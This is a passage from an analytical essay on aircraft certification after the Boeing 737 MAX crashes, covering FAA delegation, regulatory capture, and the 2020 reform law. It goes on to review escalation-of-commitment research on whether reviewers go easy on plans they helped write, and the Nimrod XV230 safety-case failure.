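The federal special committee described its work as "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not look for fault. It judged the certification system effective and pointed to a fall in the airline death rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. On the MAX, it said the FAA transferred plans to Boeing because the agency had grown more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. Delegating on that basis is reasonable if the confidence is well founded, but for MCAS it wasn't, because the engineer who recommended the transfer had the wrong version in mind.

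The committee also asked experts whether the FAA would have examined the MAX more strictly if it had reviewed the plane as an entirely new aircraft, and each said no. The committee still concluded that reviewers should look more closely at how a changed part interacts with everything around it.

The international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reached a similar conclusion but was more critical. Some of its members came from the FAA, though none had worked on certifying the MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule did not require anyone to analyse all the interactions across the whole aircraft. The panel's chairman warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. He also asked whether poor communication was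 part of the reason nobody had dealt with the consequences of making MCAS, originally a relatively benign system, much more aggressive.

In passages that the House committee quotes, the panel said the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The agency's technical staff would not have learned about MCAS's inputs or limits from the documents Boeing had to submit. The panel believed that if those staff had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface with which pilots raise the nose. The panel made this judgement with hindsight, but its members were specialists who spent two weeks on the certification documents.

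The 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process but still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It attributed this to gaps in communication and to FAA guidance that did not adequately address new technology in old designs. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

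The House majority staff went furthest, attributing the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to "regulatory capture". They took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was broken. The committee's senior Republicans interpreted compliance differently, saying in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020) that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate.

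Both sides put too much weight on whether officials followed the process. Compliance shows that they did not skip steps, but it is weak evidence about whether industry had too much influence over those steps. The two crashes show that the process failed, but not why, because regulators could certify a dangerous aircraft whether they were captured, deceived or mistaken. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence of what particular people knew when they made their decisions.

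### Was it capture?

Concealment by Boeing is the explanation with the strongest evidence. The company's papers contained at least three material facts that the FAA's file lacked: the simulator result, the sensor analysis and the revised hazard assessment. It is less clear whether the FAA had asked for these facts or had a right to them. House staff concede that Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result, and that authorized representatives did not always break a rule by staying silent. The request about the pilot manual is more serious, because the FAA official based his decision on an understanding of MCAS that Boeing's managers had made obsolete that day, and Boeing did not correct it. The timing alone doesn't show whether anyone intended to mislead him.

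A shortage of staff probably contributed. FAA officials concentrated on what they considered high risk, including the larger engines and changes to the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. A small office has to set such priorities, and with more staff it might have asked more about MCAS. But officials set these priorities partly on the basis of Boeing's two-line description, and extra engineers would have started from the same description.

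Honest error explains more of the failure than lack of expertise does, if the international panel was right that properly informed FAA staff would have demanded an issue paper. The FAA and Boeing both relied on the four-second assumption about how fast pilots react, and some of Boeing's test pilots seem to have sincerely believed the software was safe. The panel recommended that the FAA re-examine its standards for reaction time, because one faulty system can now set off several alarms at once and startle the crew. Still, only people who worked for Boeing had all the facts about MCAS, so we can't tell whether a disinterested expert with the same facts would have made the same mistake.

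Capture in the narrow sense is hard to find here, because the FAA engineer who assessed MCAS did not know the most important fact, that Boeing had strengthened the software. The agency's test pilots knew this, but no investigator reported that they recognised the danger and chose not to pursue it to please Boeing. The inspector general attributed the difference in what the pilots and engineers knew to poor communication, both between Boeing and the FAA and within the agency.

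Wei and colleagues count withheld information as a mechanism of capture, so the House staff's label is defensible under their broader definition. The June 2013 planning clearly shows a company managing what its regulator would notice. But an engineer who approves a system because nobody has told him about a redesign is not serving the company instead of the public.

The evidence of capture is stronger for the FAA as a whole than for its approval of MCAS. House staff base the charge partly on disputes in which managers overruled the agency's specialists, such as those over the rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection. The decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash adds some support, though it has an innocent explanation. Senate Commerce Committee staff added further support when they concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly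 pilots respond to an MCAS failure, but those tests took place during recertification, when everyone knew what MCAS had done. Capture may well have made the FAA less inquisitive, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused the agency to miss the danger in MCAS.

### Delegation, concealment and the agreed plan

Delegation made the concealment easier to keep up. Authorized representatives knew about the simulator result, questioned the single sensor and worried about repeated activation. They raised these concerns inside Boeing, if at all, and the FAA heard none of them. An FAA employee who knew the same things could have told colleagues at the agency without having to answer to a Boeing manager.

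Yet the FAA had kept most of the plans in 2013, and it still had little idea of what MCAS could do. Keeping the finding would have helped only if the FAA's engineer had also learned of the redesign. The international panel largely agreed. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes its opinion that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" when the FAA is sufficiently involved. On MCAS, the agency knew too little and was not involved enough to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

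That last finding also limits what we can learn from the MAX about early agreement. The FAA does not seem to have shaped the plan for MCAS enough to become attached to it, which is the worry about co-design. Nobody showed its engineers that there was a choice between a four-second test and a ten-second one, so they did not settle on the four-second test through long discussions with Boeing. If the panel was right about the issue paper, the agency needed to be involved earlier and more closely in planning MCAS.

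More FAA involvement might not have worked. FAA managers approved Boeing's method for the rudder cable even though there was an issue paper about it. But the specialists in that dispute at least knew what they were objecting to.

The MAX does show one weakness of agreeing on a plan early, which has nothing to do with the reviewer's loyalties. The plan describes the product at the time of the agreement, but the product keeps changing. If the pump company doubled the power of its motor after Maria Lund had signed the plan, the 300 bench runs would be of little use unless somebody told her and the company ran them again with the new motor. Boeing was still updating MCAS in late 2016, and some of the final flight tests of the MAX's controls used the old, weaker version.

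## What changed in aircraft certification after the crashes?

The 737 MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. To return it to service, the FAA had to approve Boeing's new MCAS software through the same Seattle office whose engineers had not understood the old version. The agency brought in a second group of reviewers to check the redesign, and the European regulator did its own review. Congress also changed the law on who may certify an aircraft and what a manufacturer has to disclose.

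### A second team checks the redesign

The second group was a Technical Advisory Board of 12 people. Eight came from the FAA, two from a research centre in its parent department, and one each from NASA and the US Air Force. They included test pilots, a software specialist and a psychologist who had studied how pilots react to unexpected events. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) treats them as independent because they were "not routinely involved in certification of the product being certificated". But most were not independent of the FAA, and they reported to the head of the service that had certified the MAX. This arrangement is a sensible guard against the self-review threat, but a weaker one against pressure from senior managers, which was the worry in the disputes over the rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection.

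From May 2019 to October 2020 the board examined the new design, the emergency procedures and the pilot training, and its pilots flew simulated failures. Boeing had considered repeated MCAS activations during development and "deemed it no worse than single unintended MCAS activation", because the company assumed the pilot would fully cancel each one. The board's pilots found that controlling the aircraft in that situation took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switch. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also now activates only once per event, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to raise the nose.

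The board judged the redesign safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA first settled 11 matters. For example, Boeing's assessment of the whole aircraft had not formally considered what would happen if the trim system and the spoilers, the hinged panels on top of the wings, both failed. Its draft fault trees, which estimate how likely a combination of failures is, contained inconsistent probabilities. Other matters concerned checklists and training. The board closed all 11 and listed eight more that did not have to delay the aircraft's return to service. Four of those eight were still open when the board reported in November 2020.

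The board still based its findings on material Boeing presented, and it used Boeing's simulator. The simulator did not reproduce the force a pilot needs to turn the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser, so the board accepted a Boeing report on that force. This reliance is uncomfortable given what Boeing had left out of the FAA's file before 2017, though hiding something in 2020 would have been far riskier for the company.

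The Seattle office itself caught one of the more serious faults during simulator tests, when it rejected the way the aircraft pitched down after two very unlikely hardware failures in the flight control computer. Boeing reclassified those failures as catastrophic and added software to detect them. The FAA's engineers seem to have been able to find an obscure danger in this system once they knew what it did, although the two crashes would also have made them look harder.

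### Europe does its own review

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the MAX in March 2017, before the crashes and in the same month as the FAA. Under an agreement with the United States, it concentrated on features flagged as new, such as the engines, the spoilers and the cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as either novel or critical. EASA missed the same problem as the FAA because it started from much the same list of concerns.

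In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would review both the redesign and the rest of the flight control system. It would ask Boeing and the FAA for information but draw its own conclusions. EASA first asked whether the MAX needed MCAS. Flight tests showed that the aircraft needed it to comply fully with the rules on handling near a stall, but could fly and land safely without it.

The review found problems unrelated to the MCAS software. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without any command. Existing wiring rules should have eliminated this risk during the original certification, and Boeing had to separate the wires. None of the advisory board's 19 requests concerned the wiring problem, although the board had looked at Boeing's wiring safety assessment. Perhaps others were already handling the repair.

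EASA's pilots tested various failures in the simulator, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA found no unsafe condition in these differences, but it criticised how little attention Boeing's process paid to human behaviour. It also recalculated the lowest height at which crews may use the autopilot, allowing them one second to notice a fault instead of half a second. It banned the MAX from certain precision approaches because Boeing had not suitably tested them with failed sensors and EASA's own tests did not fully meet its standard. EASA concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case".

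EASA worked with the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, and relied partly on their tests for one type of failure because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator. The reviewers differed on some points. EASA wanted crews to be able to pull a circuit breaker to stop a false stall warning, because it had found the workload excessive in its own simulator sessions. The advisory board would accept this only if pilot evaluations showed that the warning interfered with safe flying. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and left several of Boeing's promised improvements for its review of a later version, the 737-10.

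### What manufacturers must now disclose

In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). The provision that best fits the MAX requires the manufacturer of an airliner to tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path, or operates a critical control, without a command from the crew. The manufacturer must hand over its safety assessment and explain how the system can fail. It must also report any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any poor handling that it needs software to correct. These duties still apply when the FAA delegates the compliance finding to the company.

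The manufacturer must also report any new analysis or redesign that would materially alter what it has submitted. The FAA must set milestones for checking whether a system has changed enough to count as novel, and must make sure that pilots' manuals describe systems of this kind.

These rules would have covered most of what the FAA did not know about MCAS. Boeing would now find it much harder to argue that it had no duty to share the ten-second simulator result or the revised hazard assessment. Manufacturers must also describe systems that act on their own, regardless of how dangerous they think those systems are. This matters because Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below hazardous, according to EASA's summary of the Indonesian crash investigation.

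However, the fine for a company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules is small, at most $1 million per violation, which is roughly what Boeing stood to lose on a single Southwest aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement on the company's behalf loses any airline pilot's certificate they hold, which may well deter a company test pilot more than the fine deters Boeing.

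### Limits on delegation and pressure

The Act's limit on delegation is narrow. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must have "reviewed and validated any underlying assumptions related to human factors" before it can delegate the finding. Congress evidently had Boeing's four-second assumption in mind, but that assumption followed FAA guidance, so the agency might have validated it in 2016 and delegated the finding anyway. The FAA can also skip this step for anything it considers routine.

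Congress restored parts of the older system for choosing and supervising representatives. Since January 2022 a company that designs aircraft has needed the FAA's approval for each new member of its ODA unit. The FAA can't delegate that decision to the company, and it can withdraw its approval at any time. Boeing still chooses the candidates and pays the representatives. At large manufacturers, the FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the representatives who make findings. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a representative to talk to FAA staff, so an engineer worried about something like MCAS no longer needs a manager's permission to call them.

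It is now illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's FAA work. Interference means either "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, or assigning duties that conflict with the FAA work. The second kind is closer to what representatives complained of in Boeing's 2016 survey. Under the reporting rule, representatives report interference to an office of their own company, which investigates and then informs the FAA, so the rule may do little for those who were afraid to report pressure.

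### Disputes and outside review

The FAA's managers can still overrule its specialists, but they must now document their decisions better. For each new type of airliner, a team from the FAA and other agencies advises on the design from the first proposals onward, including on which findings the FAA should make itself rather than delegate. The FAA must answer each recommendation in writing. FAA engineers and the manufacturer can appeal certification decisions, and the agency's head of aviation safety must give written reasons for the outcome. Senior officials must disclose any private contact with the company about the appeal. No court can review the outcome, but a purely procedural reply like the one that ended the rudder cable dispute would now be harder to defend.

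The specialist teams start early, and the milestones involve the FAA again as the design develops. None of these provisions requires the agency to stay out of a manufacturer's planning. Congress seems to have agreed with the international panel that the FAA had been too little involved in planning MCAS.

The Act also changed how the FAA is judged. It repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA can no longer cite those provisions as a reason to delegate.

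Congress also ordered an outside review of the companies that hold ODAs for airliners. A panel of 24 would judge each company's safety culture and its ability to make sound decisions on the FAA's behalf. The panel could vote by majority to enter company premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. Its members were to come from the FAA, NASA, unions, airlines and other companies with ODAs, along with two independent engineers and a lawyer. A finding needed ten supporters and a recommendation needed 18, so any seven members could block a recommendation. Airlines and other ODA holders had eight seats between them, enough to block one if they voted together. That was a generous share for a panel examining their industry, although airlines have their own reasons to want safe aircraft. But the FAA had to publish any dissent and explain in public why it rejected a recommendation.

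### The door plug and the return of Boeing's certificates

In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production of the MAX. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for this and other alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The accident exposed poor workmanship in Boeing's factories, so it is a limited test of rules that mostly concern how the FAA approves designs. It is more relevant to the Act's requirement that manufacturers adopt a formal, company-wide system for managing safety risks, with a confidential channel for employees to report hazards. But Congress had given manufacturers four years to comply, and the panel blew out 11 months before the deadline.

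At the time, the FAA was still issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 itself, a task it had once delegated to Boeing. Every finished aircraft needs this certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes this to the door plug accident, but the FAA's own dates are earlier than the accident. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority.

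| Date | Who issued the certificates |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA takes over for the MAX |
| February 2022 | The FAA takes over for the 787 |
| August 2023 | FAA officials try to return the task to Boeing, but the door plug accident stops them |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin alternating weeks for some aircraft of both types |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing them for all new aircraft of both types |

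*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA had no objective criteria for returning the task to Boeing when it tried to do so in 2023. Inspections of the 737 were finding more problems, and the FAA based its 787 decision on three inspections. If this second-hand account is right, the agency was acting in Boeing's favor without new evidence to justify it, which is one sign of capture.

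The agency was more careful in 2025. After renewing Boeing's ODA for three years from June, the FAA (2025) let the company issue certificates every other week. Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's checked aircraft from the same factories in alternate weeks, so the agency could compare their findings. If Boeing's reviewers were more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. After eight months, the FAA (2026) announced that the two sets of findings were "comparable" and returned the whole task to Boeing. It said its inspectors could now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production.

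That is better evidence than the FAA offered for delegation in 2005, but the announcement gives no numbers. Boeing's reviewers also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they may have been stricter than they will be in a year.

The comparison also covered checks that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, which are easier than judging whether pilots will react in four seconds or ten. The certification of the 737-10 should provide better evidence of whether the Act works, because EASA made that aircraft the test of Boeing's promised improvements to its safety assessments.

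## Do reviewers judge less strictly a plan they helped to write?

The FAA played so little part in planning MCAS that its engineers had no plan of their own to defend. Congress responded by involving the agency earlier and more often in manufacturers' planning. If people go easy on plans they helped to write, this reform has a drawback that could not have shown up in the MAX case. Psychologists have studied a related problem since the 1970s, mostly by asking students to invest imaginary money, and accounting researchers have tested auditors on systems that the auditors had helped to design. The best-known finding from this research has only partly held up.

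### Four ways authorship could soften a judgement

Suppose Maria Lund, the regulator's engineer in the pump example, designed the mock ward test herself and agreed to the company's bench test. The pump passes both. Then a hospital reports that tired nurses on night shifts often restart similar pumps wrongly, and Lund ran her test in the daytime. To act on the report, she has to admit that her own test was poor, so she may prefer to find fault with the report. If she is biased in this way, she would dismiss criticism of her ward test but accept equally good criticism of the company's bench test.

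A plan can also narrow what a reviewer looks for. Lund might examine the pump's sensor rigorously and never think about its software. We could detect this by giving a specialist the pump's drawings without the plan. If Lund had been strict about everything in the plan but the specialist noticed a hazard she had missed, the plan had probably narrowed her view. This can happen even if she didn't help to write the plan, as EASA's experience with the MAX suggests.

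A promise is harder to take back once the developer has spent money relying on it. Lund might begin to doubt that 300 bench runs are enough. If she would ask for 3,000 while the pump is still a drawing, but not once the company has built a factory, the company's spending has changed her standard. Some reluctance is reasonable, since developers will stop consulting a regulator that keeps going back on its word, but the risk to a patient is the same whether or not the factory has been built.

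Lund may also come to like the company's engineers and not want to embarrass them. This kind of leniency would depend on her relationship with them, not on her having helped to write the plan. She would go easy on the same engineers' next pump even if she had no part in planning its tests, and she would become stricter if the company replaced them.

Helping to write a plan could also make a reviewer stricter. Lund designed the ward test, so she knows why the nurses must be new to the pump, and she is more likely than another reviewer to notice if the company recruits experienced ones.

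### Staw's experiment and its replications

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at a declining company. The company had already put $10 million into one of its two divisions, and each student had to divide another $20 million between them. Some students had chosen the funded division themselves, while others were told that another officer had. Staw also varied the five years of results students saw before dividing the money, so that the funded division had either recovered or declined further.

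Students gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. Staw called this escalation of commitment and explained it as self-justification, because putting more money into a failing division lets people go on believing they were right to choose it.

The study became famous, but for decades hardly anyone repeated it closely. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran it again with 400 people whom they had recruited online in 2018, using Staw's materials and publishing their plan of analysis in advance. On average, participants gave the first-choice division these shares of the $20 million:

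| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| The division did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| The division did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

The replication found partial support for Staw. People favoured a division they had chosen themselves, but by less after a failure ($1.4 million) than after a success ($2.5 million). Self-justification should matter most after a failure, when there is something to justify. People who had made the first choice also gave a failing division less than half the money, and about $3 million less than they gave a successful one. If reviewers behave like this, those who helped to write a plan will be somewhat too generous to it but will still change their minds when the evidence goes against it.

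Even this weaker effect doesn't appear reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found that who had made the first choice didn't matter. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better. With that sample, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. Dhanda and colleagues, in the same article as their partial success, report failing to replicate a 2007 study in which personal responsibility and the prospect of regret had increased escalation.

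A difference in procedure may explain some of the disagreement. Staw asked students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out, partly because writing a justification might affect people's decisions by helping them remember the information. If writing the justification is what commits people to a choice, safety reviewers are closer to Staw's students than to the Polish participants, because they often have to record why they accepted a plan. But the two replications were not designed to test this, and they differed in other ways too.

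*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that pooled studies of escalation and compared many possible causes, one of which is responsibility for the first choice. Pooling gives a broader view than a single study but does not settle the matter. Flaws in the original studies carry over into the pooled estimate, which will also be too high if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no effect.

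### Did they write it, or did they like it?

People's existing preferences could explain Staw's result more simply than self-justification does. Suppose that after a division fails, people who like it put in $9 million and people who prefer the other division put in $5 million. Everyone who chose the division likes it, so that group averages $9 million. If only half the people who take over someone else's choice like it, their group averages $7 million. The $2 million gap looks like self-justification, but it comes entirely from the difference in preferences between the groups.

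Two experiments in *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) support this explanation. Participants who preferred the option first chosen, but had not chosen it themselves, reinvested about as much as those who had. Once the researchers accounted for preferences, responsibility for the choice had no further effect.

If Lund read the company's plan and thought it excellent, she might be as slow to abandon it as if she had written it. She might also readily drop a plan that she had half written under protest. If so, a rule that bars authors from judging their own plans would let admirers of a plan judge it and exclude some reluctant co-authors. The regulator would do better to ask candidates for the reviewer's job what they thought of the plan.

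Self-justification may still play a part. In a 1980s experiment, people who felt more discomfort about a choice that had turned out badly also tended to invest more in it. Other researchers found that people who had started a course of action interpreted information they already had in a way that favoured reinvesting. The second result is more relevant to safety review because reviewers mostly weigh evidence and rarely allocate money.

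### Can accountability or a new reviewer help?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making decision makers more responsive to evidence. Making a bad outcome less threatening to them was among the most effective. Commitment to a failing course of action also fell when people had to answer for how they made a decision, and tended to rise when they had to answer for how it turned out.

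If Lund were accountable for the process, her superiors would judge her by whether she looked for evidence against the pump and weighed it fairly, not by whether the pump reached hospitals on time. The experimental support for this approach is poor. Later researchers followed the original procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They then tried a stronger version with more participants and still found no effect.

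Judging people by how they reach decisions can also go wrong in an organisation that mistakes correct paperwork for good reasoning, as FAA managers seem to have done in the rudder cable dispute.

Somewhat better evidence supports handing the later decision to someone new. In *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024) recruited 99 students and asked some of them to circle the letter "a" in a page of text for one minute. Some of these students chose their own target, and others received one chosen by a fellow student. Another group did not do the task but took over from someone who had tried and failed to reach the target. Everyone in the analysis then said how they would split two more minutes between the old target and a new task.

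Students who had set the target themselves wanted to spend 71% of the time on it, compared with 60% for those who had worked toward someone else's target and 51% for those who had taken over from a predecessor. Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically significant. A second experiment, with 109 students, also suggested that people who inherit a goal are less likely to persist with it.

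The newcomers were less attached to the old target, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions. They split their time almost evenly, and their answers varied only about half as much as those of the students who had set a target. People who know little about either option might do the same. A new safety reviewer may likewise find it easier to reject a plan but be less able to judge whether it should be rejected.

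A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Dunegan and his co-authors tested the idea in a working organisation and found "conditional support" for making different people responsible for the first decision and the next one. More recent work is less encouraging. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists the outcome as mixed.

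A successor can also take on a predecessor's commitments. In *Vicarious entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) proposed that people may escalate their commitment because of what someone else has already invested. Olivola (2018) tested a broader version of this idea. In one of his examples, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if another person had put time, effort and money into it.

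Of these experiments, Olivola's comes closest to Lund's promise. The company paid for the factory, but she may still hate to see its money wasted. Anyone who replaced her would face the same sunk cost. In the 787 lightning dispute, the cost of scrapping the finished wings would have been just as obvious to an FAA manager who had never met anyone from Boeing. Replacing the reviewer should therefore reduce the influence of pride and friendship more than the influence of money already spent.

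### Auditors who check systems they designed

An internal auditor is an employee who examines the company's own systems, including internal controls such as a rule that whoever orders goods can't also approve payment for them. An auditor who helped design the rule and later checks whether it works faces a self-review threat, which the accounting profession's international code of ethics recognises. The threat arises from the auditor's position, so it applies even to an auditor who would be fair.

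Church and Schneider, in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design?*, found that auditors who had helped design a control system were able to stay objective about it. They noted that research on decision making, of the kind Staw began, suggests instead that such auditors will be reluctant to find fault with the system.

This study deserves more weight than another experiment with students would, because its participants were auditors and their task was to judge a system, which is close to what Lund does. Unlike students, auditors are trained and employed to find fault, which may have protected them from bias. Still, it is a single study, and it may have found no bias because it was too small or too artificial to detect a modest one. Internal auditors also work for the company whose systems they check, so they resemble Boeing's authorized representatives more than a regulator's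 staff.

The self-review rule can still be sensible despite this result, because a profession may reasonably forbid a usually harmless arrangement if the occasional harm is serious and outsiders can't detect it. But the rule's existence is not evidence that reviewers who help with a plan judge it less strictly.

### How far does this carry over to safety review?

The escalation experiments differ from safety review in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. Participants spent a few minutes on an imaginary company, whereas a reviewer may spend years on a plan and has a reputation at stake, which should strengthen the attachment. But a reviewer also has training, colleagues who read the same file and a legal duty to the public, which could weaken it. Age and business experience don't seem to be enough protection. In an experiment with 285 business people on executive MBA courses, those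 with more personal responsibility for a failing product were generally more committed to it.

A larger difficulty is that a reviewer can be committed to a plan without being committed to approving the product. Staw's students stuck to their first choice by spending more on it. But if Lund sticks to her plan and the pump gives an overdose in a bench test, she refuses to approve the pump. Pride in the plan then makes her stricter, because she will resist the company's argument that one overdose in 300 runs is close enough. It makes her too lenient only when the pump passes and new evidence suggests that the tests were wrong. Experiments on escalation are therefore most relevant to decisions about reopening a plan, such as the one the FAA's engineer might have faced if he had known that MCAS had become stronger.

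The size of the bias also matters. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, making the first choice raised spending on a failing division by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that writing a plan shifted reviewers' judgements by as much and those judgements follow a bell curve. About 61% of reviewers would then pass a product that half would otherwise pass, and about 4.4% would pass a much worse product that only 2.3% would otherwise pass. The bias would mostly change close decisions, but its effect on the worst products would still be worrying if thousands of patients depended on each decision.

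Researchers have measured some of the four biases much better than others. They have tested people's attachment to their own choices many times, with mixed results, but mostly on investors and managers in invented companies. A pooled analysis of 98 estimates found clear evidence that people are reluctant to waste money in ordinary decisions, though the strength of this reluctance depended on the kind of decision. Applying that finding to a regulator thinking about a developer's factory is an inference. The evidence for loyalty comes from studies such as those Kwak collected, which did not involve regulators. The best evidence here for the narrowing effect of a list of hazards is the history of the MAX, in which two agencies missed the same thing, but that history can't show what they would have found without the list.

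A regulator could test most of this on its own staff, using old files and the method of the letter-circling experiment. One inspector would write a test plan for a device, a second would read and sign it, and a third would receive only the drawings. All three would then judge the same results, which would contain one fault the plan covers and one it doesn't. If the author excused a fault that the signer caught, authorship would be the likely cause. If the author and the signer both missed the fault outside the plan and the third inspector found it, the problem would be reading the plan first, and barring authors from the final decision would not solve it.

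## What happened when reviewers joined the work in the Nimrod and aducanumab cases?

In 2019, some staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, began a year of joint analysis with Biogen, the maker of an Alzheimer's drug called aducanumab. The agency's statisticians took part for about three months and then were no longer invited. This created a rough, unplanned comparison between reviewers who kept working with the developer and reviewers who did not. Both groups studied the same trials, but they disagreed about whether the drug worked. The failure in an older British case, involving a military aircraft called the Nimrod, was simpler. The independent adviser approved a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

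### A safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct, in a bay with no fire suppression system. The duct dated from about 1969, and the manufacturer had made the danger worse with modifications in about 1979 and 1989.

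The safety case was the best chance to notice the fire hazard. Military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the hazard and prevented the crash.

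The executive summary of *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the hazard that destroyed XV230, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

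In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### How the independent adviser came to sign

QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the company's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings, and never clarified its role. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully either. It had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Because QinetiQ's role was so vague, each organisation could easily have assumed that another was doing the checking.

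The meetings made this worse. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". He complained that slides lead an audience to watch rather than think. Slides also contain only what the presenter chose, so a reviewer who has read nothing else can hardly ask about an omitted hazard.

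Deadlines seem to have mattered most inside BAE, where "work was rushed and corners were cut". Haddon-Cave described the ministry as under pressure from budgets more than from deadlines. Its logistics organisation had to cut output costs by 20% in five years, and he thought this distracted people from airworthiness. He called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant" and did not blame a deadline for its signature. He also found a widespread assumption that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

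BAE misled its reviewers, but they could have protected themselves by reading what it had written. It is harder to call this capture. QinetiQ's customer was the ministry, not BAE, and there is no sign that QinetiQ helped to write the safety case, so it had no work of its own to defend. The ministry's team did, because it accepted BAE's first two phases and then wrote the third. People who judge their own work kindly might well rate H73 as tolerable, but so might people who simply believed the Nimrod was safe, and the team seems to have believed that before it started writing.

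BAE accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised "unreservedly" in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed services to write safety cases themselves instead of outsourcing them to industry, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write its original safety case, and very few knew it existed. In his 2017 speech, he quoted a study from an earlier rail inquiry that predicted employees who helped produce a safety case would feel "stronger commitment to the arguments". Psychologists treat that kind of commitment as a source of bias, but the rail investigators wanted more of it because people who understand a safety case are more likely to follow it.

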